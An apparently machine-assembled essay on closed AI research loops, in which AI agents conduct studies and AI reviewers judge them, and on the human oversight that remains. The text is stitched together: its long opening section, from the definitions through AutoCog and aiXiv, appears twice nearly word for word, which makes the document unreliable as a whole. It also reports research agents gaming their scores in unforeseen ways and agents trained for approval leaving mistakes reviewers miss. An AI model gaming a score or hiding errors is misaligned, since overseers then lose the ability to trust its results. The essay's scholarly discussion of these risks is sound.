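# AI-produced research evaluated by other AI, and what it means for human oversight

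## What a closed research loop is

A *closed research loop* is a research cycle in which AI proposes and conducts studies, AI evaluates them, and the evaluations guide the next round without a human decision. The cycle starts when a researcher picks a question, designs a study, runs it, analyses the data and writes up the result. Other researchers then review the write-up, and their judgement affects which question comes next. Until recently, people did nearly all of this. Large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take on every step, including the review, in fields where experiments run on a computer.

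The AI systems in such a loop have two jobs. A *research agent* carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next steps within them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly and excludes chatbots that a scientist has to prompt at every step. An *AI reviewer* judges a research plan, its code or a finished study. The same underlying model can do both jobs, which is a large part of why people argue about closed loops.

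### One turn of the cycle

In a hypothetical example, a research agent is trying to improve a program that recognises disease in photographs of tomato leaves. Growers often take pictures in poor light, so the agent tests whether adding artificially darkened copies of the training photographs makes the program more accurate. It trains one version with the darkened copies and one without, then tries both on 500 other photographs. Accuracy is 81% without the copies and 85% with them. The agent writes a paper, and an AI reviewer reads it. A person or an AI then decides whether the next study should try the same method on potato leaves.

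AI can do all of this, but people usually still make some of the decisions, often at the start. Fujimura (*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, 2026) separates three decisions that people have tended to keep: setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to make public. In Fujimura's system, a person sets the area in a sentence or two, the agent does the rest, and every run of the final evaluation is reported. Over five runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions and pursued five, on subjects such as tree cover and wetlands.

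Even one sentence from a human seems to have strongly influenced what the model studied. During development, Fujimura removed computer science as the set field and added a sentence hinting at societal problems. The same model went from studying workflow caches to studying the monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial pollutants, in drinking water, and 14 of its 15 candidate questions now concerned societal problems. This was not a controlled comparison, since other parts of the instructions changed too.

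AI can also help design studies. In each of Fujimura's runs, a second model criticised the agent's five best candidate questions. The criticism never changed which question the agent picked, but it always changed what the agent compared or measured. In a study of crop diversity, it led the agent to replace a computer-classified map with farmers' own declarations, because a method calibrated and tested on the same map would share the map's errors.

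Running the experiment is easy to automate when the experiment is a computation. Fujimura's agents, for example, used a single laptop for between 6.5 and 11.7 working hours per draft. For other experiments, the agent needs a robot or human participants. The analysis and writing come after the experiment.

The remaining step is choosing the next question, which makes the process a loop. In *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent changes some code, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if a score improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that the harder decisions are what to run next and what to abandon, and that a loop guided only by a score tends to keep making small refinements to its current best result. Its system leaves those decisions to a program that encodes one researcher's taste. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026),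 a scientist normally edits the proposed hypotheses and selects one for the next round, but in an autonomous mode the AI makes the selection.

### Who or what decides

Suppose AI does the tomato research, and a plant pathologist reads the paper and decides whether to believe it and whether to study potatoes next. *DiscoveryAgent* in its normal mode is close to this, at least in how the research direction is chosen.

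Without the pathologist, an AI reviewer still comments on the paper, but whether the claim is accepted depends only on a test on 2,000 new photographs sent in by growers. If the version with darkened training copies does better on these, the claim is accepted and the agent moves on to potatoes. Otherwise the agent drops the idea, even if the reviewer liked it. The new photographs are an *external check*, meaning something other than a model's opinion that can show a result is wrong. Proof checkers and physical experiments are other examples. The photographs are also a *held-out test*, because the research agent never saw them and could not optimise against them.

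*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this sort, called AutoCog. It studies how people choose between two products when several experts of differing reliability have rated both. People supply the task, the limits on possible experiments and models, and two starting theories, each written as a program that makes choices. Language models then design an experiment for which the two theories predict different choices, collect answers from participants online, compare the answers with each theory's predictions, and rewrite the weaker theory. Over five cycles and 250 participants, the best theory's squared prediction error fell from 0.093 to 0.0097.

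To test whether the models were simply repeating psychology textbooks, Jagadish and colleagues gave AutoCog simulated participants who followed odd rules, such as alternating between the options. AutoCog found theories that matched four of the six rules within five cycles and needed up to 20 for the other two. This suggests that data can correct for the models' prior assumptions, though slowly. The models' judgment is still part of the loop, because an AI arbitrator interprets each comparison and recommends what to revise, but the arbitrator cannot change the participants' choices.

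In the remaining arrangement, no new photographs arrive. The AI reviewer finds the tomato paper convincing and approves it, so the agent moves on to potatoes. This is the only arrangement in which the loop is fully closed, because AI judgement alone decides whether the work is accepted and what the agent studies next.

Parts of such a loop already exist. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a publishing platform where AI systems can submit and revise papers, and a panel of five AI reviewers accepts a paper if three vote for it. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full loop. A person supplies a research problem. From then on, AI critics accept, return or reject work at most stages. An AI reviewer scores the draft, another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, and a "meta-reviewer" either approves the paper or sends the idea through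 the process again.

ScientistTwo writes up an idea only after it beats the best existing method on standard benchmarks (shared sets of test problems), so not all of its verdicts are pure opinion. However, the system also tunes its ideas using results on those benchmarks, so they are not a held-out test. I would call this a nearly closed loop.

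## What a closed research loop is

A *closed research loop* is a research cycle in which AI proposes and conducts studies, AI evaluates them, and those evaluations guide the next round of studies without a human decision. In the usual cycle, a researcher picks a question, designs and runs a study, analyses the data and writes up the result. Other researchers review the write-up, and their reviews affect which question comes next. Until recently, people did nearly all of this. Large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take on every step, including review, in fields where experiments run on a computer.

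The AI systems in such a loop have two jobs. A *research agent* carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next steps within them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly and excludes chatbots that a scientist has to prompt at every step. An *AI reviewer* judges a research plan, its code or a finished study. The same underlying model can do both jobs, which is a large part of why people argue about closed loops.

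### One turn of the cycle

In a hypothetical example, a research agent is trying to improve a program that recognises disease in photographs of tomato leaves. Growers often take pictures in poor light, so the agent tests whether adding artificially darkened copies of the training photographs improves the program. It trains one version with the darkened copies and one without, then tries both on 500 other photographs. Accuracy is 81% without the copies and 85% with them. The agent writes a paper, and an AI reviewer reads it. A person or another AI then decides whether the next study should try the same method on potatoes.

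AI can do all of this, but people usually still do some part of it, often at the start. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) separates setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to make public. In Fujimura's system, a person sets the area in a sentence or two, the agent chooses the question, and Fujimura reports every run of the final evaluation. Over five runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions and pursued five, on subjects such as tree cover and wetlands.

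Although the human contribution sounds small, one sentence of instruction seems to have strongly influenced what the model studied. During development, Fujimura removed computer science as the set field and added a sentence hinting at societal problems. The same model went from studying workflow caches to studying the monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial pollutants, in drinking water, and 14 of its 15 candidate questions now concerned societal problems. This was not a controlled comparison, since other parts of the instructions changed too.

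AI can also help with the design. In each of Fujimura's runs, a second model criticised the agent's five best candidate questions. The criticism never changed which question the agent picked, but it always changed what the agent compared or measured. For a study of crop diversity, the agent replaced a computer-classified map with farmers' declarations, because a method calibrated and tested on the same map would share the map's errors.

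An experiment is easy to automate when it is a computation (Fujimura's agents ran theirs on a single laptop). For other experiments, the agent needs a robot or human participants. Analysis and writing come after the experiment.

The last step, choosing the next question, turns a single study into a loop. In *autoresearch*, a 2026 system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent changes some code, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if a score improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that the harder decisions are what to run next and what to abandon, and that a loop guided only by a score tends to settle into small refinements of its current best result. Its system refers those decisions to a program that encodes one researcher's taste. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a scientist normally edits the proposed hypotheses and selects one for the next round, but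 in an autonomous mode the AI selects its own.

### Who or what decides

Suppose AI produces the tomato paper, and a plant pathologist reads it and decides whether to believe it and whether to study potatoes next. *DiscoveryAgent* in its normal mode is close to this, at least in that a person chooses the direction.

In a variation on this example, there is no pathologist. An AI reviewer still comments on the paper, but its opinion doesn't affect what happens next. Growers send in 2,000 new photographs. If the version with darkened training copies does better on these, the claim is accepted and the agent moves on to potatoes. If it doesn't, the agent drops the idea. The new photographs are an *external check*, meaning something other than a model's opinion that can show a result is wrong. Proof checkers and physical experiments are external checks too. The photographs are also a *held-out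 test*, because the research agent never saw them and could not optimise against them.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this sort, called AutoCog. AutoCog studies how people choose between two products when several experts of differing reliability have rated both. Human researchers supply the task, the limits on possible experiments and models, and two starting theories. Language models then design an experiment on which the two theories disagree, collect answers from participants online, compare those answers with each theory's predictions, and rewrite the weaker theory. Over five cycles and 250 participants, the best theory's mean squared error fell from 0.093 to 0.0097.

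To test whether the models were simply repeating psychology textbooks, Jagadish and colleagues gave AutoCog simulated participants who followed odd rules, such as alternating between the options. It found theories that matched four of the six rules within five cycles and needed up to 20 for the other two. This suggests that the data can override what the models learned in training, though sometimes slowly. The loop still relies partly on a model's judgment, because an AI arbitrator interprets each comparison and recommends what to revise, but the arbitrator cannot change what the participants chose.

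In the remaining arrangement, there are no new photographs. The AI reviewer judges the tomato paper convincing, and the agent moves on to potatoes because of that approval. Only this arrangement is a fully closed loop, because AI judgement alone determines whether the result is accepted and what the agent studies next.

Parts of a closed loop already exist. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a publishing platform that lets AI systems submit and revise papers, and accepts a paper if three of its five AI reviewers vote for it. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to a full loop. A person supplies a research problem, and AI critics then accept work, send it back or reject it at most stages. An AI reviewer scores the draft, another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, and a "meta-reviewer" either approves the paper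 or sends the idea back through the process. The system writes up an idea only if it beats the best existing method on standard benchmarks (shared sets of test problems), so not every verdict rests on AI opinion alone. However, the system also tunes its ideas using results on those benchmarks, so they are not a held-out test.

The literature uses "closed loop" more loosely than this, for almost any system whose results feed into its next step. Jagadish and colleagues use it this way for AutoCog. Ding and colleagues do too, but they also distinguish loops by what drives the feedback, and count one as externally validated only when an outside check decides whether a result revises the next hypothesis. Of the 24 working systems they examined, nine fed results back. In seven of these, an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer drove the loop. For another, the developers claimed a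 loop but gave no evidence of how it worked. The only externally validated case was CAMEO, a materials-science platform that predates language-model agents. ChatBattery ends with a real laboratory synthesis but did not qualify, because the synthesis only confirms a final candidate and does not guide further hypotheses.

These counts are rough. When a second person re-coded ten of the systems, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy for only half of them. AutoCog seems to pass the test, but external checks inside the loop still look rare.

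### From Adam to language-model agents

In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described a "robot scientist" called Adam in *The Automation of Science*. Adam formed hypotheses about which yeast genes encode particular enzymes, designed experiments to test them, grew the yeast with laboratory robots, and interpreted the growth measurements before starting again. It tested 20 hypotheses, and the growth data supported 12 for which no earlier evidence existed. King's team then checked some of Adam's conclusions by hand.

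Adam relied on a good deal of earlier human work. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped build the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam used as background knowledge, and designed the basic format of the experiments. The experiments also could not show whether a finding was already known. Six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support in the published literature, and Adam had treated them as open only because its database was incomplete.

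Research agents that run on language models had appeared by 2023. One of them, ChemCrow, gave a language model expert chemistry tools. The AI Scientist followed in 2024 and covered more of the research cycle. It comes up with an idea, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and automatically reviews its own paper, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). The new agents could attempt far more kinds of question than Adam. But Ding and colleagues point out that in the older systems the goal of the search usually came with a way of checking it, while a language model's general skill at reasoning and using tools comes with no such check.

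### Reviewing, reproducing and replicating

An AI system that evaluates a study may review, reproduce or replicate it, and the difference matters. *Reviewing* a study means examining it to judge whether its methods and evidence support its claims. *Reproducing* it means running the same analysis on the same data and getting the same result. *Replicating* it means asking the same question again with new data. The last two definitions follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which warns that some fields swap the words. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, adopted the opposite usage in 2016.

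In the tomato example, suppose the research agent tried 40 different degrees of darkening and reported only the one that scored best on the 500 test photographs. With 500 photographs, chance can easily shift the difference between two versions by about two percentage points, so the best of 40 tries may well show a gain of four points even if darkening does nothing. A reviewer who has only the paper sees a sensible comparison and passes it. Someone reruns the published code on the same photographs and gets 85% again, so the result reproduces. But the two versions tie on the growers' new photographs.

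Rerunning the code could not have exposed the problem, because the rerun would repeat the same mistake. In a fully closed loop, the agent would already be darkening potatoes.

A study can also report correct numbers and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Fujimura's AI reviewer reran all five first drafts and reproduced the reported numbers each time. In the last run, the regenerated paper matched the original byte for byte. That study asked whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match wetlands with similar water patterns, and its abstract reported an improvement. But the agent had also run control tests with scrambled data, and these produced changes just as large. The reviewer, which had the full records and not just the paper, flagged this as a critical flaw, and the agent rewrote its conclusion to say that it had not shown that the satellite data helped.

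Human research shows the same gaps between these tests. In April 2026 a large project called SCORE published its checks of journal papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to reproduce 143 papers and matched the original results precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 164 papers with independent evidence. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), about half of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the same direction, and the effects were less than half their original size.

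A finding can be true even if an attempt to reproduce it fails. Much of the failure to reproduce papers was due to missing material. Papers reproduced precisely 77% of the time when the original researchers had shared both data and code, compared with 11% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. The project also found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related, so passing one is weak evidence that a paper would pass another. Approval from any reviewer, AI or human, has the same limitation.

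### What oversight means

From here on, *oversight* means that people can see what the AI systems do, understand enough of it to judge it, and stop or correct it. All three are necessary. In the tomato study, a person with complete logs could see the 40 attempts, but that isn't much use unless they know why 40 attempts on one test set are a problem. Knowing this doesn't help much either if the potato study is already running and nobody has the authority to halt it.

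Having a person somewhere in the process is a much weaker condition. Ding and colleagues found at least one point of human involvement in 21 of their 24 systems, but in many of these the person did nothing more demanding than supply a topic or a template. Only nine of the 24 released the random seeds or execution traces an outsider would need to retrace a run.

Fujimura's system does better on visibility. Its agents commit their plans before running the experiments, link each claim to its evidence, and provide a single command that regenerates the results. A person could also have refused any request for permission, although the agents never made one. Understanding is harder, because somebody has to work through all those records. *DiscoveryAgent* includes "audit agents" to help the scientist follow what the system does over a long project. These agents may well be necessary, but the scientist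 then judges the research partly through another AI system's account of it.

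## Four views on letting AI judge AI research

Few people want research to run as a closed loop in which AI alone decides what to believe and what to study next. People disagree about how close science can safely come to that, and about which human decisions and outside checks have to stay. Most of the arguments belong to one of four views, which conflict less than they first seem to, and some people hold more than one.

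### AI review only has to beat human review

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list many well-known faults of human peer review. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree. They miss major errors, take a long time, resist unorthodox findings, and can be swayed by who the author is. Editors also struggle to find willing reviewers.

On this view, it is a mistake to compare AI reviewers with an ideal reviewer who catches everything. An editor who turns down an AI review gets a human review instead, so that is the right comparison. The argument has three premises:

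1. Journals and conferences need some way to judge papers, and at present they use human reviewers.
2. A substitute has to do at least as well as those reviewers, but it does not have to be free of error.
3. AI reviews are now better than human ones.

Therefore, journals and conferences can rely on AI reviews at least as much as they rely on human reviews today.

King and Worthington, both at Harvard, supply the third premise. They compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts and report that the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They are more cautious about the conclusion, warning that a change of policy could have worrying downsides. They did not measure how much the AI reviews improved the papers or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI review.

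The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, hold a weaker version of this view. Submissions roughly doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the conference needed over 28,000 people to handle them, nearly three times as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The AI gave no score or recommendation and replaced nobody. This is justified even if AI reviewers are no better than people, as long as they notice some things that people miss.

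Neither version quite makes the case for a closed loop, because King and Worthington's AI reviewed drafts by university faculty. That case also depends on the assumption that AI reviewers do as well on AI-written papers, which may contain different mistakes.

Even an AI reviewer that matches human reviewers may not be good enough, because human review is only one of several filters. Journals had accepted all the papers in the SCORE project, and it took new evidence to show that about half did not replicate. A fully closed loop has no second filter of this kind, so its reviewer may need to be much better than a human one. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) objects that using AI to review AI papers only moves the problem, because someone still has to evaluate the reviewers.

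### The loop may close only where an external check decides

The quality of the reviewers matters much less if they do not have the final say. Ding and colleagues think an AI discovery is trustworthy when "a verifier, not the model's own judgment, decides what counts". The clearest example is formal mathematics, where a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, however confident the model sounds. In chemistry, the ChemCrow team reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

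The reasoning is that a language model can write a convincing case for a false claim, and a second model may accept it. An external check, such as the growers' new photographs in the tomato example, does not depend on convincing anyone. So AI can run the whole cycle where such a check decides which results stand, but elsewhere an AI reviewer's approval should not be enough to accept a result.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reach a similar position from running a team of research agents at Anthropic. They call a problem "outcome-gradable" if a score can measure success, and argue that automating research on such problems is already practical. As a result, people spend less time on ideas and more on designing the tests. Designing them is hard because the agents found ways of *gaming the score* (raising it without achieving what it was meant to measure) that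 none of the researchers had predicted.

Much research has no such score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, at which AI has improved quickly. But according to the companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, open-ended research often gives no immediate sign of success, and researchers have to backtrack or try something unconventional. The essay reports that experts rejected both papers that agents produced in a first trial, though it calls the findings tentative.

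Kapoor and colleagues do not propose a rule about when AI may judge research, but the gap they describe suggests how to apply one. An agent's success on problems with a clear score is weak evidence that it can work unsupervised on problems without one.

External checks can be slow, which is the obvious drawback of insisting on them. AI as Normal Technology points out that the slowest step limits the whole process. If an external check takes up half of a research cycle and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, the cycle still takes just over half as long as before.

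Kapoor and colleagues use the example of drug development, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials take years. They criticise people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to remove such obstacles, and also people who end the discussion by treating existing institutions as fixed. They would rather ask how to make drug testing faster. For closed loops, this approach means working on cheaper and quicker checks, without assuming that peer review must stay as it is.

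### Science needs people who answer for it

In the essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025), the computer scientist Chenhao Tan bases an argument on the view that science is a problem of allocating resources. Possible studies are endless, while time, attention and funding are limited, so each choice of study expresses a judgement about what matters. For example, a clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but not whether studying that disease was the best use of the money. Tan and Haokun Liu followed the essay with a full paper in February 2026.

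Tan writes that AI may become good at some of these choices, but that nobody can hold it accountable for them. Scientists should therefore keep selecting what to pursue and evaluating the results, and should take responsibility for what they publish. Tan also compares full automation to using a forklift at the gym, which lifts the weights without making anyone stronger. If the purpose of science is for people to understand more, a loop that produces correct papers nobody understands does not achieve it.

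Matthew Botvinick and a co-author take a stricter view in their contribution to *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023). They argue that humans are the only existing agents that control their own actions and voluntarily submit to a system that regulates them, so key scientific decisions should stay with human scientists. They would keep this limit no matter how intelligent AI became, because they think treating AI systems as persons would have bad consequences well beyond science.

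*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an AI system cannot lose a job or a professional licence, go to prison, or compensate people it harms. The argument is that research involves deciding what matters and making claims that other people act on, and that somebody must answer for both, which an AI system cannot do. On this view, people have to make these decisions, even if an AI would make them more accurately.

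Many people made some version of this argument in October 2025, when researchers at Stanford University held Agents4Science, a conference with AI systems as the main authors and reviewers. In comments collected in Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers*, Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called the conference "a satire of the present". He said that science consists of human interpretation, judgement and critique, which a pipeline cannot replace. Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra argued that authorship requires contribution, integrity, accountability and consent, and that AI cannot offer the last two.

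Other critics objected that AI does not perform well enough. Karin Verspoor of RMIT University said that AI models are unreliable at the edge of knowledge, which is where new science happens. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University called AI too flawed to review papers without human intervention. Better systems could in principle answer these objections, but greater accuracy would not answer those of Abbass or Botvinick.

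Humans had a larger role in the conference than its description suggests. According to David Powers of Flinders University, who attended, AI reviewers cut 254 eligible papers to 80, and human reviewers then chose the final 48. In Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems* (2025), Ali Knott of Victoria University of Wellington said the event was acceptable as an experiment, but as a substantive research conference it would violate New Zealand guidelines that make human researchers responsible for research outputs.

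In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London distinguishes the shared practice of science from "what's happening with a computational system". Leslie is concerned that a predictive model captures only a small slice of that practice. The rest includes science's institutions and history, and past injustices that affected who could do science and whose questions went unanswered. An AI reviewer might judge a paper on tomato leaves quite accurately and still miss the question of why nobody studied a crop that poorer farmers depend on.

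The weak point is what human responsibility means in practice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that if a person merely signs off on an automated system's output, someone may seem accountable even though nobody has really reviewed the work. It also argues that blaming whoever gave the final approval is too simple, since model developers, laboratories and funders each know and control different things. It proposes that every autonomous system have a "responsibility map" showing who is responsible for what.

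*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) replies more directly, proposing that AI editors hold authority for as long as they perform well, with public records of their decisions and independent appeals. This could make bad decisions easier to find and reverse. But it would not give an injured patient anyone to sue, and the appeals would repeat the original bias unless they were truly independent. Whether this is enough depends on whether accountability is mainly a way to get better decisions or something we owe the people they affect.

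### The loop is most dangerous in AI safety research

For most research, a wrong verdict wastes time and money until somebody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that research on *alignment*, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, is different. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they are discussing plans to have AI agents do more and more of this research as the agents improve. They set aside the possibility that the agents are deliberately sabotaging the work. Their argument runs roughly like this:

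1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI system is safe, because that would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to run substitute tests, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply.
2. People make systematic mistakes in these judgements, and so will AI agents that learn from human approval.
3. Mistakes in AI-produced research will probably be harder to find than mistakes in human research. One reason is that training an agent to win approval tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers miss.
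4. A falsely reassuring result could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Therefore, agents have to get these judgements right the first time, and people should not rely on the agents' safety research until there is good reason to think they can.

Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like these *hard-to-supervise*, meaning that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Such tasks exist in other sciences too, so the fourth premise is the one that distinguishes safety research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics could recover from being wrong for decades, and growers can go back to the old program if the potato study turns out to be wrong.

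King and Worthington's point about fair comparison applies here too, since human safety research also contains undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, so they need the third premise. Holding back also has a drawback. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and that handing well-specified problems to AI would free people to work on vaguer ones. They disagree with Bowkis and colleagues less than this may suggest, because they also say that most alignment research today lacks a gradable outcome.

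### Where the views are compatible

AI review and human accountability are easy to reconcile if the AI only advises. In *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), a system for writing scientific papers with AI, AI reviewers can point out gaps and suggest revisions, but a human "manuscript owner" can overrule them and has to approve the work at eight points, from the scope of the study to its final release. AAAI-26 also left final decisions to people, but many respondents to its survey still objected on principle that AI undermines the trust and human effort in peer review.

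External checks and accountable people mostly serve different purposes. An experiment can show whether a claim is true, while people can decide whether it was worth testing and answer for how others use it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) combines both in one argument. It predicts that if machine reasoning becomes abundant, science will run short of well-chosen questions, contact with the physical world, well-supported conclusions and accountable authority. More AI reviewers could help with the analysis behind some of these, but they cannot provide a physical experiment or be held accountable.

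Some critics of research agents already combine the two concerns. According to Ding and colleagues' summary, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that today's agents are capable co-scientists but choose problems in a biased way. They also object that standard benchmarks test single answers and do not show whether a closed loop reaches valid results.

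The warning about safety research follows from the demand for external checks. For an advanced AI system, the most informative check would be how it behaves once deployed, which comes too late to protect anyone. So a person could consistently want AI reviews of every paper, external checks on every claim that allows one, a named human who answers for each publication, and stricter rules for AI safety. These views conflict when an AI review replaces the human decision and nothing outside the loop can overrule it.

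### Where they part

The urgency of these concerns depends partly on whether AI can produce studies worth judging. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to keep struggling with open-ended research for now. Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on agents being good enough that people hand over safety research to them, yet still prone to mistakes that people miss. Tan's argument applies whether or not AI can produce such studies.

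The views divide more sharply on whether AI reviewers can tell sound studies from flawed ones. Replacing human reviewers is justified only if AI does at least as well as they do on AI-written papers. A fully closed loop requires AI to catch nearly everything that would otherwise mislead the next study. The case for insisting on external checks depends on AI reviewers missing a meaningful number of serious errors, since otherwise the checks would add little but expense. Verspoor and De Silva also need AI reviewers to be unreliable for their arguments to hold, but Botvinick does not.

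An AI reviewer could have a good average record and still miss the mistakes that an AI author tends to make. These would be *correlated errors*, which several systems tend to make on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Relying on a panel of AI reviewers makes sense only if their errors are largely independent of the author's and of each other's. Strongly correlated errors would strengthen both the case for external checks and the warning about safety research.

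External checks must cover enough research to be useful and withstand agents that try to game them. If they work only for mathematics and a few scored problems, letting AI research proceed without human review only where a check decides the result would leave most of science to humans. Supporters could accept that, but their position would then be much closer to Tan's in practice.

The views also differ on what entitles a reviewer to authority. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* depends on a good track record being enough, and on having a trustworthy way to measure that record. Tan and Botvinick's argument depends on a track record not being enough without a person who can bear the consequences. It also requires that person to understand the work well enough to refuse it, because otherwise they are responsible in name only.

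Finally, the views depend on how much harm a mistake does if it is found late. King and Worthington's comparison is most persuasive where later research can correct what a reviewer misses. Bowkis and colleagues' argument requires safety research to be an exception, where some mistakes can't be corrected later.

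## Can AI systems produce studies worth evaluating?

AI can produce papers, but whether they are worth reviewing depends on how well the AI runs an experiment, how well it designs one, and whether it picks a question that matters. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. In the tomato example, the agent might train both versions of the program without bugs but compare them on photographs it had already used to choose the degree of darkening. Even a perfect comparison would be of little use if growers can spot the disease by eye.

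The evidence so far is strongest that AI systems can carry out studies and weakest that they can choose good research questions. Much of it comes from the people who built the systems, so it matters who judged the work and what they could see.

### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, the best-documented system. The system works only on machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. An early version modified code that a person supplied, but the later version writes its own.

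A person names a broad theme, and a language model writes research proposals on it, each with a problem, a new method and an expected result. The model also searches databases of published papers to avoid repeating existing work.

The experiments then form a branching tree. One run tested whether slowing down learning in parts of a neural network would stop the network from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a handwritten digit by its colour instead of its shape. The agent's first program built a set of coloured digits. In one later branch, the agent fixed a crash and added a second dataset. In another, it made sure that every combination of colour and digit appeared in the data.

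For each branch, a model writes a plan and code, runs the code and plots the results. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images finds the plots unclear or misleading, the system marks the branch as buggy and may try to repair it later. Another model chooses which working branches to extend, based on their scores, how the training went and the quality of the plots.

This search has four stages. The agent gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, does the main experiments, and runs *ablations*, which remove or change one component at a time to see which ones matter. After each stage, a model picks the most promising branch as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats some experiments with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

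Next, the system combines its plots into figures, writes the paper and revises it. An AI reviewer then writes five reviews under the guidelines of a major conference and merges them into a decision to accept or reject. Writing one paper takes from a few hours to more than 15 hours.

AI models judge the work many times before the final review, as they select which results to pursue and which to abandon. A reader of the finished paper sees almost none of those decisions.

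### What human reviewers thought

In 2025 Lu and colleagues sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshops run alongside the conference and have lower standards for acceptance. This one covered ideas in deep learning that had not worked. The organisers agreed to the test and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

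One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept and 7 an accept. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it. Lu and colleagues had decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-written paper because the field had no agreed standards for publishing such work, so they withdrew it. The other two papers fell short of acceptance.

This was a fairly low bar. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. The three papers were also not typical of the system's output, because Lu and colleagues kept the most promising work at each stage, checking among other things that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. They changed nothing in the papers, and they correctly point out that without this selection the system would still have written the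 same three, along with others. But a closed loop would have to find those three by itself.

The researchers judged that one of the papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. They also listed common faults in the system's work, including naive ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations. Today's models are much stronger, so this is evidence about what AI systems could produce in 2025.

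Lu and colleagues also found that papers written by newer models received higher scores from their AI reviewer. Sakana AI (2026), which developed the system with several universities, calls this a "clear scaling law". The trend is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on how accurately the AI reviewer judges papers.

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, was a conference with AI as lead author and first reviewer. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that it received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

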